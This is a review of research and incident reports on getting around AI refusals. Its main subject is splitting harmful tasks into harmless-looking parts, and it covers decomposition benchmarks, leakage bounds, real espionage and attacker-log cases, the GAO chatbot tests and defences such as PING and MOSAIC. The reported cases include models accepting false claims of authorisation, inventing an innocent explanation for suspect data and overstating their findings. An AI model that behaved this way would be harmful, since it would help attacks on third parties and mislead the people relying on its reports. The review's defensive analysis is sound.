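*LLM Censorship* (2023) described the general problem before most of the experiments. People can ask for permissible pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something impermissible, so censoring outputs cannot guarantee safety unless it also severely limits the model's usefulness. The paper recommended treating this as a computer-security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

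In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) ran an early experimental test of this idea by pairing capable models that refuse harmful requests with weaker open models that comply but often fail. In one test, the goal was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw in each of 300 cases. Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded in none of them because it refused. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in only 2.0% because it lacked the skill, and in 3.3% when it worked through the task in parts by itself. The two models together succeeded in 42.7%.

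The word "safe" in the paper's title covers both Opus, which refused the task, and Llama, which was not capable enough to do it. Combining them removed both protections, even though Opus received only harmless requests and answered them properly. Better refusal training would not have helped, and Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm without producing a harmful output.

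The gain depended on which weaker model was used. Mistral 7B rose from 24.3% alone to 49.7% with Opus, but Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25.3% to 31.3%. GPT-4 judged the code, and no security experts checked it. Judging errors could easily account for Mixtral's 6-point gain, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%.

As a result, a developer may test a model before release and correctly find that it is safe alone, but that finding may go out of date when someone else releases a model that complements it. Jones and colleagues do not conclude that developers should withhold every useful ability. A model that can only explain server logs might help an attacker, but it would also help the people defending the server.

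### Measuring misuse uplift

To know how much a refusing model contributes, a researcher needs harmful tasks that the weaker model cannot do alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, argue that earlier tests lacked such tasks. Strong models such as GPT-4o did not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published, and weak models could solve most standard safety tests. They define misuse uplift as

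Δ(*T*) = *r*ₐₜₜₐ꜀ₖ(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*)

Here *T* is a set of harmful tasks, *r*_attack is the share that someone completes with the stronger model's help, and *r*_weak is the share that a weak, compliant model completes alone.

GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 candidate questions (an appendix implies 7,500), using an existing set of questions about hazardous knowledge called WMDP as a starting point. Brown and colleagues then applied three filters:

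- **Answerable:** three strong models that rarely refused had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions.
- **Refused:** a safety-trained Claude model had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
- **Hard:** weak models had to get the question wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 questions about biology.

The weak model in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the share of the 50 multiple-choice questions answered correctly when the strong model received the question directly and when it received only parts and Qwen combined the answers. The last two columns are for two versions of the method.

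| Strong model | Direct | Divided, earlier version | Divided, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

Dividing a task obtains answers that a model would otherwise have withheld, but it does not make the model more capable. It made the most difference for models that refused the most. o3-mini already answered most questions directly and gained only about 4 points. On WMDP questions, which strong models answer without refusing, division made the results worse.

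GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the parts it received, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. They refused or otherwise failed to answer the rest, but the answers they gave were enough to help Qwen with many of the questions.

#### How much of the gain is guessing?

GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to about 50%, a gain of 44 to 49 points, overstates the misuse uplift because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, whereas a person who meets a refusal can still guess. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and Qwen alone scored close to that. Measured from 25%, GPT-5's help added 20 to 26 points. The uplift would be smaller still if measured from the 28% to 33% that Qwen scored when it worked on the questions in parts without any strong model.

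The same correction applies to the final score. If someone knows the answer to a share *x* of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is

*x* + 0.25 × (1 − *x*)

A score of 45.3% corresponds to *x* = 27%, and 50.6% to *x* = 34%. By this estimate, Qwen knew the answer to roughly a third of the questions with the help of GPT-5's partial answers, not half.

Uplift also depends on which open model is used. Brown and colleagues repeated the test, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with much stronger open models. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, an uplift of zero. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71%, but its own refusals had lowered its score alone, so removing those refusals would eliminate part of the 37-point gain. Low uplift is not reassuring in itself, because the open model may already be able to answer most of the questions, as Qwen3-235B could.

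#### How far the numbers reach

If the 50 questions are a sample of a wider field, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the difference between GPT-5's two results could easily be due to chance. The gap between direct and divided requests is far too large to be due to chance.

An answer counted as correct if three models agreed on it, and one of those models, GPT-4.1, had written the questions. Choosing the right option is also much easier than carrying out laboratory work. Another 15 questions, on cybersecurity, produced a smaller uplift, partly because models refused fewer of them directly. Developers have since replaced every strong model in the table, so the figures are better evidence about the measurement method than about current products.

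#### Detecting the parts

Brown and colleagues also tested whether software could distinguish parts of the refused questions from parts of WMDP questions. Llama Guard 3, an open classifier, had an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is random guessing. On ordinary jailbreak prompts, it reached 0.71. Training it on examples of the same kinds of prompt raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

There may be a limit to how well such training can work, because the researchers labelled a part as unsafe based on the question it came from, and some parts may contain no trace of that question. WMDP is also a demanding comparison because its questions concern hazardous subjects too. Parts of a harmful question would be easier to tell apart from requests for recipes or holiday plans, but those parts would also be much rarer in ordinary traffic.

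They then built a stateful monitor, which stored each user's most suspicious requests and judged them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUROC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. When the researchers set the monitor to catch 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of its alarms were correct. Judging requests separately did far worse when harmful requests made up 1% of the total or less, with fewer than 2% of alarms correct. The monitor also depends on linking each person's requests, which is difficult if someone uses several accounts.

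### Divided tasks for agents

Brown and colleagues tested what a model would tell someone, while *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Kothamasu and colleagues, introduces DecompBench, a benchmark for what an agent will do. Its 253 harmful tasks include data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. They run in a test environment with working databases, file storage and messaging. Each task had to be clearly harmful as a whole but divisible into parts that look harmless. It also had to need several steps that depend on one another and be too difficult for a weak model.

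Kothamasu and colleagues checked how difficult the tasks were by giving them whole to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. The model didn't refuse any of them, but it completed none.

Seven models received each task whole and then in parts. Their conversation history was erased between parts, so only the changes they had made to the files and databases carried over. The table gives the range for six models and shows Qwen3-Coder-30B separately because it refused much less from the start.

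| Outcome | Six models, whole | Six models, divided | Qwen3-Coder, whole | Qwen3-Coder, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Completed the harmful task | 0–2.8% | 42.7–68.3% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six models include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the problem isn't limited to older models. The scoring even makes a refusal more likely to be counted when a task is divided, because refusing any one part counts as refusing the task, and the tasks had about six parts on average.

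It is less clear that the models should have refused more of the parts. Three safety classifiers labelled about 97% of the parts harmless, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed. If 3% of parts look harmful and the parts are independent, the chance that a six-part task contains at least one harmful-looking part is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. The models refused between 5.5% and 16.6% of the tasks, so they may have refused mainly where some sign of harm remained.

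Dividing the tasks also made them easier, which accounts for some of the rise in completed tasks. Qwen3-Coder completed about 21% of the whole tasks that it did not refuse and about 33% of the divided ones. The other models refused too many whole tasks to allow this comparison. Division had the opposite effect on WMDP questions, where it lowered accuracy. The effects differ perhaps because an agent can lose track of a long task more easily than a short question.

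When models failed the divided tasks, it was usually because they lacked the skill. Refusals accounted for only 2.8% to 32.1% of the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. A lower completion rate on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of better judgement.

Audit tampering and financial crime make up nearly half of the benchmark. The larger models ran it only once. Fixed rules checked about three-quarters of the conditions for success. GPT-4o judged the rest, and its judgments matched one researcher's on 91% of a sample.

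### Harm as information gained

If each response can be acceptable when the responses together are not, a safety guarantee has to cover all of them. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure their combined harm, which it treats as what a person learns about the answer to a forbidden question.

Let *q* be the forbidden question and *A* the set of answers that the provider wants to keep from the person. Before using the model, the person gives each answer *a* a probability *p*(*a* | *q*) of being right. After *k* exchanges with the model, which together form a record *h*, that probability becomes *p*(*a* | *h*, *q*). The leakage is

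*L*(*h*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *h*, *q*) × log [*p*(*a* | *h*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*)]

where Σ means adding up the results for every answer in *A*. The logarithm measures how much the person's confidence has grown. Multiplying by the final probability gives more weight to answers that the person now believes. If confidence in the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 with natural logarithms. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but its leakage is only 0.02, because the person still doesn't believe the answer.

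The formula does not depend on whether a response looks harmful, so a hundred harmless-looking answers can leak more information than a single alarming answer that is wrong.

#### The bound

A model's responses vary, so the theory uses the average leakage over the responses that the model and its defence might give. The defence meets the bound if

average *L*(*h*) ≤ ε

for every possible set of *k* requests and every starting belief that the provider wants to guard against. The Greek letter ε (epsilon) is the most leakage that the provider will accept. Checking this directly is close to impossible, because the number of possible sets of requests grows enormously with *k*.

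A provider could instead limit each exchange separately. If no single exchange leaks more than ε on average, Glukhov and colleagues prove that *k* exchanges leak at most

*k*ε + *D*

where *D* is an extra amount that arises when the exchanges depend on one another. In some cases *D* is zero, for instance when the responses are independent given what the person believed at the start. The limits then simply add up. To keep the total below 1 over 100 exchanges, the provider must hold each exchange to 0.01, and over 1,000 exchanges to 0.001. The count has to include exchanges in separate conversations, where the defence has no record of what came before.

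#### Why honest users pay

A tighter limit also restricts what other people can learn. Let *U* be the average amount of information that an honest user gains from a response. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, under a defence that limits each exchange to ε,

*U* ≤ ε + min (*H* + *R*)

*H* is the uncertainty about the honest user's question that would remain for someone who already had the information about the forbidden question. *R* is the information the response gives about *permitted* answers to the forbidden question. The minimum is the smallest value of *H* + *R* over all the forbidden questions and starting beliefs that the provider guards against.

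For someone who wants to bake bread, *H* is large because knowing the answers to forbidden questions would not help with the recipe, so the limit hardly affects them. But a vaccine researcher may ask a question whose answer largely coincides with a forbidden one. *H* is then close to zero, and the researcher can learn little more than ε unless *R* is large. Since ε must shrink as the number of exchanges grows, protecting against a patient adversary most restricts the people whose legitimate work is closest to the danger.

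The formula gives an upper limit on usefulness, and a poorly designed defence could reduce usefulness for honest users more than the formula requires. The limit applies only to providers that want a guarantee against misuse, so a provider that settles for making misuse slower or riskier does not have to meet it.

Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to data privacy. Organisations once tried to anonymise records by removing names, until researchers showed that combinations of the remaining details could still identify people. Differential privacy is a mathematical response that adds random noise to limit how much a release can reveal about any one person, though the noise also makes the data less useful. Glukhov and colleagues propose a similar use of randomness for language models, which would make the models less useful too.

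Applying the theory to a real service would be hard because a provider cannot observe what its users believe. In experiments, Glukhov and colleagues instead used a smaller model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions, and found that divided questions leaked more information than a standard jailbreak method and triggered fewer filters. The theory also counts only the information a user gains. An agent that alters an audit record in DecompBench may do harm without telling the user anything new, so a comparable limit for agents would have to cover changes to files, accounts and databases.

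## What has happened in real use?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state ran it against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

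The attackers had built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude and collected the results. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the instances had no information about the wider purpose. The attackers also falsely claimed that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic calls the cover story the key to getting Claude to take part, but its account does not separate the effect of the cover story from the effect of dividing the work. It also does not compare the divided attack with the same attack made as a single request in chat. The case fits the laboratory results on divided tasks, but it can't show how many refusals were prevented by dividing the work.

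The campaign got past refusal training but went on long enough for monitoring to detect and eventually stop it. Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations, some of which the attackers had already breached.

### How much of the attack was Claude's work?

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, judging by the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage.

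Outside specialists doubted the estimate. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* covered the dispute over how autonomous the operation was. Critics in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had played down the human role, and some suspected the claim was marketing. The critics thought the case confirmed what security professionals already knew, that AI tools speed up attacks.

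Both sides could be right about the facts. Software works in many small, fast steps, so it will account for a large share of any count of actions. People still chose the targets and decided when to break in and what to steal. Such a decision, even one that takes two minutes, can matter more than four hours of searching.

Some details in Anthropic's account support the critics. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source security software, and Claude frequently overstated its findings. It sometimes reported login details that did not work, so people had to check its results. But Anthropic finds the use of ordinary software more worrying, because if attackers mainly need coordination, less skilled groups may soon be able to run similar campaigns.

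### Help that looks like ordinary work

Some crimes need help that a model could hardly refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes suspected campaigns to get remote jobs by deception, in software engineering and other fields. The people involved used OpenAI's models to prepare application materials. OpenAI says that it could not determine their location or nationality, but that their behaviour was consistent with schemes others had linked to North Korea.

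Banning the accounts was the safeguard that worked. It is hard to identify misuse from a single request, because honest job-seekers ask for the same help with their CVs. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI says it looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions.

This kind of activity continued after earlier bans. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) described a similar set of banned accounts in February, before the June report, though different people may have been behind the two sets.

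How much the model added is uncertain, since people can write false applications without AI. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports a later disclosure, in which OpenAI found that a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scam used ChatGPT for its advertisements and promotional text. The estimate covers the whole scam, including the pressure on victims to pay, not just the part that depended on ChatGPT.

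### What attackers' own logs contain

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published a study of prompt logs from attackers' machines. The logs came from programming assistants, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Talos concluded that the models' safeguards gave little protection. Usually, an attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. Some attackers also spread risky work over several sessions and files. The table summarises five cases.

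| Case | What the model did | Resistance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for flooding websites with traffic | Wrote most of it for an unskilled operator | Objected repeatedly, but only after supplying the basic functions | Operator appeared to control nearly 2,000 televisions |
| Bulk email to people who may not have signed up | Built and ran the system | Objected, then reversed its view | System worked, with persistent faults |
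| Attacks on cryptocurrency apps | One model resisted; an uncensored model did the work | Operator switched models | Theft of records on more than 1,300 users |
| Password guessing | Wrote and ran the software | Refused some of the same operator's other requests | About 1.9 million guesses, none successful |
| Theft of login details | Helped to build the software | Unknown, because no conversation survived | Data from 54 systems |

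In the email case, the model had enough information to refuse, so better judgement could have prevented the failure. It recognised that the recipients had no relationship with the sender and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the recipients were his former users, and the model accepted this even though the data sets' names pointed to other companies. It also made up an innocent explanation for those names.

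In the traffic-flooding case, the model objected more strongly as the operator's purpose became clearer, but by then he had working software. The refusals still made his work harder, because he had to persuade the model again whenever something broke.

Hephaestus, a system that ran intrusions for months without supervision, resembled the espionage campaign more closely. Its builders divided the work among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the full objective. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that any model resisted. It says the operators broke into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia.

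In other cases, models continued to refuse. One declined to run an attack on a live website without written authorisation. Another agreed to run checks that only read data, but refused to change anything on a working system. These refusals mattered most to novices, who depended on the model for both the plan and the execution.

Refusing all such requests would have stopped legitimate work too. One researcher, apparently working within an authorised programme, listed which systems he was and was not allowed to test. The model cooperated, and he produced more than 40 findings. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection but that models were "in a tough spot", because some people look for security flaws for a living. Even Talos often could not tell whether someone had a real client.

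Estimates of how much AI contributed to these crimes also need care. In a cryptocurrency-mining operation that took over as many as 582 machines, Cisco Talos found AI in use throughout the operator's servers, but no recovered conversation connected AI to the mining software. Skilled attackers gained much more from the models than beginners, whose projects often worked poorly and who struggled to improve them. Logs from an expert's machine are therefore poor evidence of how much the same model would help a novice.

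Talos chose its cases to cover the breadth of what it found, so the mix in the table does not show how common each outcome is. Cisco also sells security products, and Biasini advised companies to build their own protections rather than trust the models' safeguards. That is a reason to be more cautious about the general verdict on safeguards than about the individual transcripts, which it doesn't undermine.

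### The government's test of four chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, to test how people could use commercial AI for attacks. In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released that November, reports that two of the four produced information for an attack with an explosive device, and two produced information for attacks on the electrical grid.

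GAO assigned the scenarios at random and tested each platform once. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO did not disclose which platform gave which result. Readers therefore cannot use the results to rank the companies.

Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report, recounts that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts, which failed on all four platforms. They then adapted to the answers they received and got what they wanted from each platform in less than 12 hours. In every test, safeguards denied requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got around them with techniques that GAO describes as common.

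The investigators used individual subscriptions, so their tests are better evidence of how refusals hold up under persistent questioning than of how scaffolds affect them. All four platforms would have scored perfectly on a benchmark that recorded only their responses to the prewritten prompts.

#### How GAO judged the plans

GAO called information viable if a person could probably carry out a plan based on it. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations and checked whether someone could buy the materials. They did not build a device, and because of safety and time constraints they did not verify every step.

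The plans contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one plan had roads in the wrong place and that in another case high walls would have made the targets hard to see. An attacker might discover such errors on a visit, as the investigators did, so the errors make the plans less reliable but not harmless.

GAO acknowledges that the information was not new. It says the chatbots helped by combining existing information into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. That is plausible, but all four tests used a chatbot, so they do not measure how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine.

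#### The companies' replies

Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings, but it did not dispute that a determined tester could obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. Mascaro reports that OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, also said they were continuing to improve safety. All four companies said they had strengthened their models or safeguards since the spring. GAO's results are therefore evidence about the earlier versions, and only repeating the tests could show whether the changes worked.

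Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three, or about 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. He takes this as a sign that responses can pass individually while the conversation as a whole fails. That is possible, and it would match the experiments on divided tasks. But the three substandard responses might have contained most of the dangerous information, or OpenAI's standard for a bad answer might differ from GAO's standard for a viable plan. The same experts could distinguish these explanations by judging what remains after the three responses are removed.

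The investigators already had the information by the time the companies acted. After the testing ended, one company suspended the investigators' account, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors.

### Why cases do not give a rate

These reports establish that people have obtained harmful work from commercial models that developers had trained to refuse it. How often this happens is a different matter, because a provider can count only the operations it catches:

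total operations = operations caught / share caught

A provider that catches ten operations has caught half of them if there were 20 in total, but only 1% if there were 1,000. Nobody outside the provider knows that share, and the provider can only estimate it. An increase in published cases may therefore mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

The known cases are also unusual. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign because it was sustained, and Talos could study only attackers who had left their files exposed. Someone who asked a model for a little help and protected their logs would probably appear in neither account.

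GAO's investigators planned their tests in advance, which avoids this kind of selection, but four tests are too few to estimate a success rate. If each independent test had only a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed about 5% of the time. The investigators were also prepared to spend up to 24 working hours on each platform, and many users would give up much sooner.

A provider can see only how its own models are used, so a safeguard can appear to work even when the attacker succeeds elsewhere. In the cryptocurrency case, the first model's provider could have seen a user make suspicious requests, meet resistance and leave, which would look like a success. Only the attacker's own files showed that he had moved to an uncensored model and completed the task. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude, so its suggestion that the espionage campaign probably reflects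 how attackers use other leading models is an extrapolation.

According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. Like the 1.9 million unsuccessful password guesses, this is evidence of intent and perhaps of a failed refusal, but it does not show that the model made anyone more dangerous.

Incident reports cannot measure misuse uplift, because they do not show what the same person would have done without the model. The Talos logs contain hints both for and against uplift. One operator got a model to assemble a file for an attack that he could not easily have built alone, but the cryptocurrency attacker found another model when the first resisted. A direct test would give similar teams the same task, each with a search engine, a freely available model or a leading chatbot, and ask experts to judge the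 plans without knowing which tool each team had used. GAO had the experts and the chatbots, but no teams working without chatbots.

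## How can refusals be made to hold within one session?

Cisco Talos and GAO both found models that refused at first but complied later in the same session. Developers can counter this with training, a check before each action, software that reads each exchange, and a monitor that follows the whole run. Each measure has a drawback, usually more refusals of legitimate requests or extra computing.

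### Refusals lost in later training

Companies often take a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it on examples of the work they want done. The examples are harmless, but training on them can still make the model refuse less often. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained five models on demonstrations of ordinary web browsing or programming and then gave them harmful tasks. The table shows each result before and after the training.

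| Model and type of work | Harmful tasks refused | Harmful tasks carried out | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 26% → 7% | 33% → 64% | 2% → 22% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 4% → 4% | 21% → 55% | 5% → 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 11% | 49% → 60% | 3% → 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 15% → 3% | 43% → 66% | 72% → 72% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 14% → 1% | 63% → 72% | 23% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 6% → 3% | 58% → 86% | 70% → 85% |
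| GPT-4o-mini, code | 40% → 37% | 30% → 42% | 41% → 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 20% → 3% | 50% → 78% | 51% → 84% |

After the training, agents carried out more harmful tasks in every row, but refusals fell in only six of the eight. Part of the rise reflects greater skill, because an agent must be able to navigate a website to carry out a harmful task on it. GLM refused 4% of harmful web tasks both before and after the training, but carried out far more of them afterward. Llama did refuse less. Before the training, it carried out about 44% of the harmful web tasks it did not refuse. At that rate, the drop in refusals alone would have raised the share of harmful web tasks it carried out from 33% to about 41%, and most of the remaining rise to 64% probably reflects better browsing.

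Whether harmless training weakens refusal depends on the data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless data sets, producing 138 versions (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 2026). In 84 of them, the harmful compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusal every time in the seven main models, while training on a set of school maths problems almost never did. Harmful compliance also varied by up to 26 points between versions that differed only in the random seed of the training run.

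Even the maths problems are not reliably safe. Cao and colleagues found almost no change in Llama-3.1-8B after training on them, but *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method that protects the internal structure behind refusal, reports a substantial loss of safety when the same model was trained on the same data in the ordinary way. A developer therefore cannot assume that a data set is safe because it passed one test, and has to test refusal again after each round of training.

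The damage to refusal also seems to occur just before the answer begins. Cao and colleagues computed a harm detector from each original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, it still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. At the last position before the answer, harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side. In the versions with weaker refusal, the detector's original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The fine-tuned models still carried the information about harm, which suggests that a small intervention at the start of the answer might restore refusals.

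### Choosing how the reply begins

Hahm and colleagues propose PING (Prefix Injection Guard), which pushes a model toward refusing harmful requests by adding a prefix to its reply. They had noticed that every refusal by the original Llama model on their web tasks began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning, the model almost always began with an action instead. When they forced each reply to start with "I can't", the fine-tuned model refused every harmful web task. It also refused many ordinary ones, and its success rate fell from 22% to 10% on web tasks and from 84% to 47% on programming tasks.

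PING searches for an opening that does less damage:

1. A capable model such as GPT-4o writes five candidate openings.
2. Software tries each one on a small set of harmful and ordinary tasks. The score is the share of harmful tasks refused plus the share of ordinary tasks not refused.
3. The best openings guide the next round. After 20 rounds and 100 candidates, the software picks the one with the highest score.

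The winning openings are general statements about helping with harmless tasks and declining harmful ones, so the model can go on to either help or refuse. On average, PING raised refusal of harmful tasks by 66 points on the web and 45 in programming, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 2. However, the Llama programming agent still refused only 36% of harmful tasks.

The position of the text matters a great deal. When Hahm and colleagues optimised a similar text for the end of the user's prompt, the Llama web agent refused 14% of harmful tasks, against 79% with the text at the start of the reply. Customers of closed models usually can't choose the position, since the providers in the study do not let them write the start of a reply. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, though, placing the text at the end of the prompt raised refusals by 66 points.

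PING takes few resources because it doesn't change the model's weights, but for the same reason it protects only the scaffolds whose builders install it. Its search also identifies refusals by matching set phrases, a method that produced misleading results in Gringras's study. The search may therefore favour openings that produce those phrases over openings that stop the action.

### Refusal as an action

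An agent whose tools include no way to decline has to refuse outside the format it uses for everything else. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, which adds a refusal tool. At each step the agent plans, may write out a safety check, and then calls a tool, gives a final answer or refuses, which ends the run and records a reason. Unlike SafeKeep, which judges the request once before the agent starts, MOSAIC lets the agent check again after every tool result, which helps when the danger appears only partway through the run.

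Agarwal and colleagues could not retrain GPT-4o and GPT-5, so they gave these models only the new instructions and the refusal tool. They trained four smaller open models to use the scheme. The harm score in the table measures how much of AgentHarm's harmful tasks the agent completed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
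| GPT-4o | 0% → 92% | 0% → 19% | 0.31 → 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0% → 91% | 0% → 24% | 0.11 → 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 0.18 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 0.09 → 0.08 |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 0.02 → 0.03 |

The GPT models became safer, but by less than the jump in refusals from 0% to over 90% without any training suggests. When GPT-5's recorded refusal rate was 0%, its harm score was only 0.11, although it scored 0.68 on the matching harmless tasks. Something was already keeping it from completing most of the harmful work. It may have often declined or held back in ways that the refusal count missed. Its refusal rate then rose by 91 points, while its harm score fell by only 0.05. GPT-4o's harm score fell by 0.24, which is a large improvement.

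The drawback was that GPT-4o refused 19% of harmless tasks and GPT-5 refused 24%, up from none. AgentHarm's harmless tasks closely resemble its harmful ones, so an ordinary office would probably see fewer refusals. On a different set of harmless tasks, completion rose slightly for both models, to 93% and 99%. A security team or a fraud investigator, whose normal work resembles AgentHarm's tasks, would notice the refusals much more.

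#### What the training added

For the open models, another AI model compared every pair among four attempts at the same task and chose the safer and more appropriate attempt in each pair. An attempt earned 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, so its score ranged from 0 to 3. With this training method, the model learns only from differences in score among the four attempts. It would learn nothing if a judge labelled all four "appropriate", but pairwise comparison can still reward the best one. Smaller terms in the reward favoured correct formatting and short turns.

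Training affected the models differently. Qwen2.5-7B became safer, while Phi-4, which had refused 43% of harmless tasks, became more useful and somewhat less safe. Success rates for malicious instructions hidden in tool results rose from 28% to 39% for Phi-4 and fell from 30% to 18% for Qwen3-30B. Small differences in the table mean little, because six runs of the Qwen2.5-7B training with identical settings produced refusal rates between 75% and 94% on harmful tasks.

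Agarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with the refusal tool but without the separate safety check, and it refused 59% of harmful tasks instead of 87%. That is outside the range of the repeat runs, so the check seems to help this model. Not every model needs it, because the trained Qwen3-4B used it in only 0.1% of turns and still refused 89% of harmful tasks. After training with the check, Qwen2.5-7B's turns were about 50% longer, and the check took up about a fifth of their text. Also, nothing forces the model's next action to agree with what it wrote in the check. In a run logged in the GAP study, for example, Claude identified a jailbreak and then requested the secrets anyway.

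### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training scores the model's answer, which is useful because a false claim of permission makes a request look better without changing what the answer contains. In the first stage, the model learns to choose among answering fully, giving only general guidance, and declining with a reason and an alternative. OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match, so the test is now whether the response would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the prompt seeks instructions for wrongdoing. Stated intent still counts, so the model should refuse to give even general information to someone who announces a plan to hurt people.

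Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. On openly malicious requests about illicit activity, automated grading found the safe-completion model slightly less safe, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

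The comparison between GPT-5 and o3 showed larger differences, but those models differ in many ways besides safety training. GPT-5's unsafe answers were less frequent than o3's and also less serious. Among unsafe answers to a set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The method works better for conversation than for actions. A model can describe car theft in general terms and leave out the useful details, but there is no equivalent partial way to send a confidential contract. The reward also depends only on the final response, so in principle an assistant could email the contract, write a careful refusal and still earn a high score. Applying the method to agents would require scoring their tool calls too.

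A model that gives the safe part of an answer releases more information than one that refuses outright, and someone who divides a task may combine several safe parts. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, in which the model refuses the same requests as before but explains why and offers constructive alternatives.

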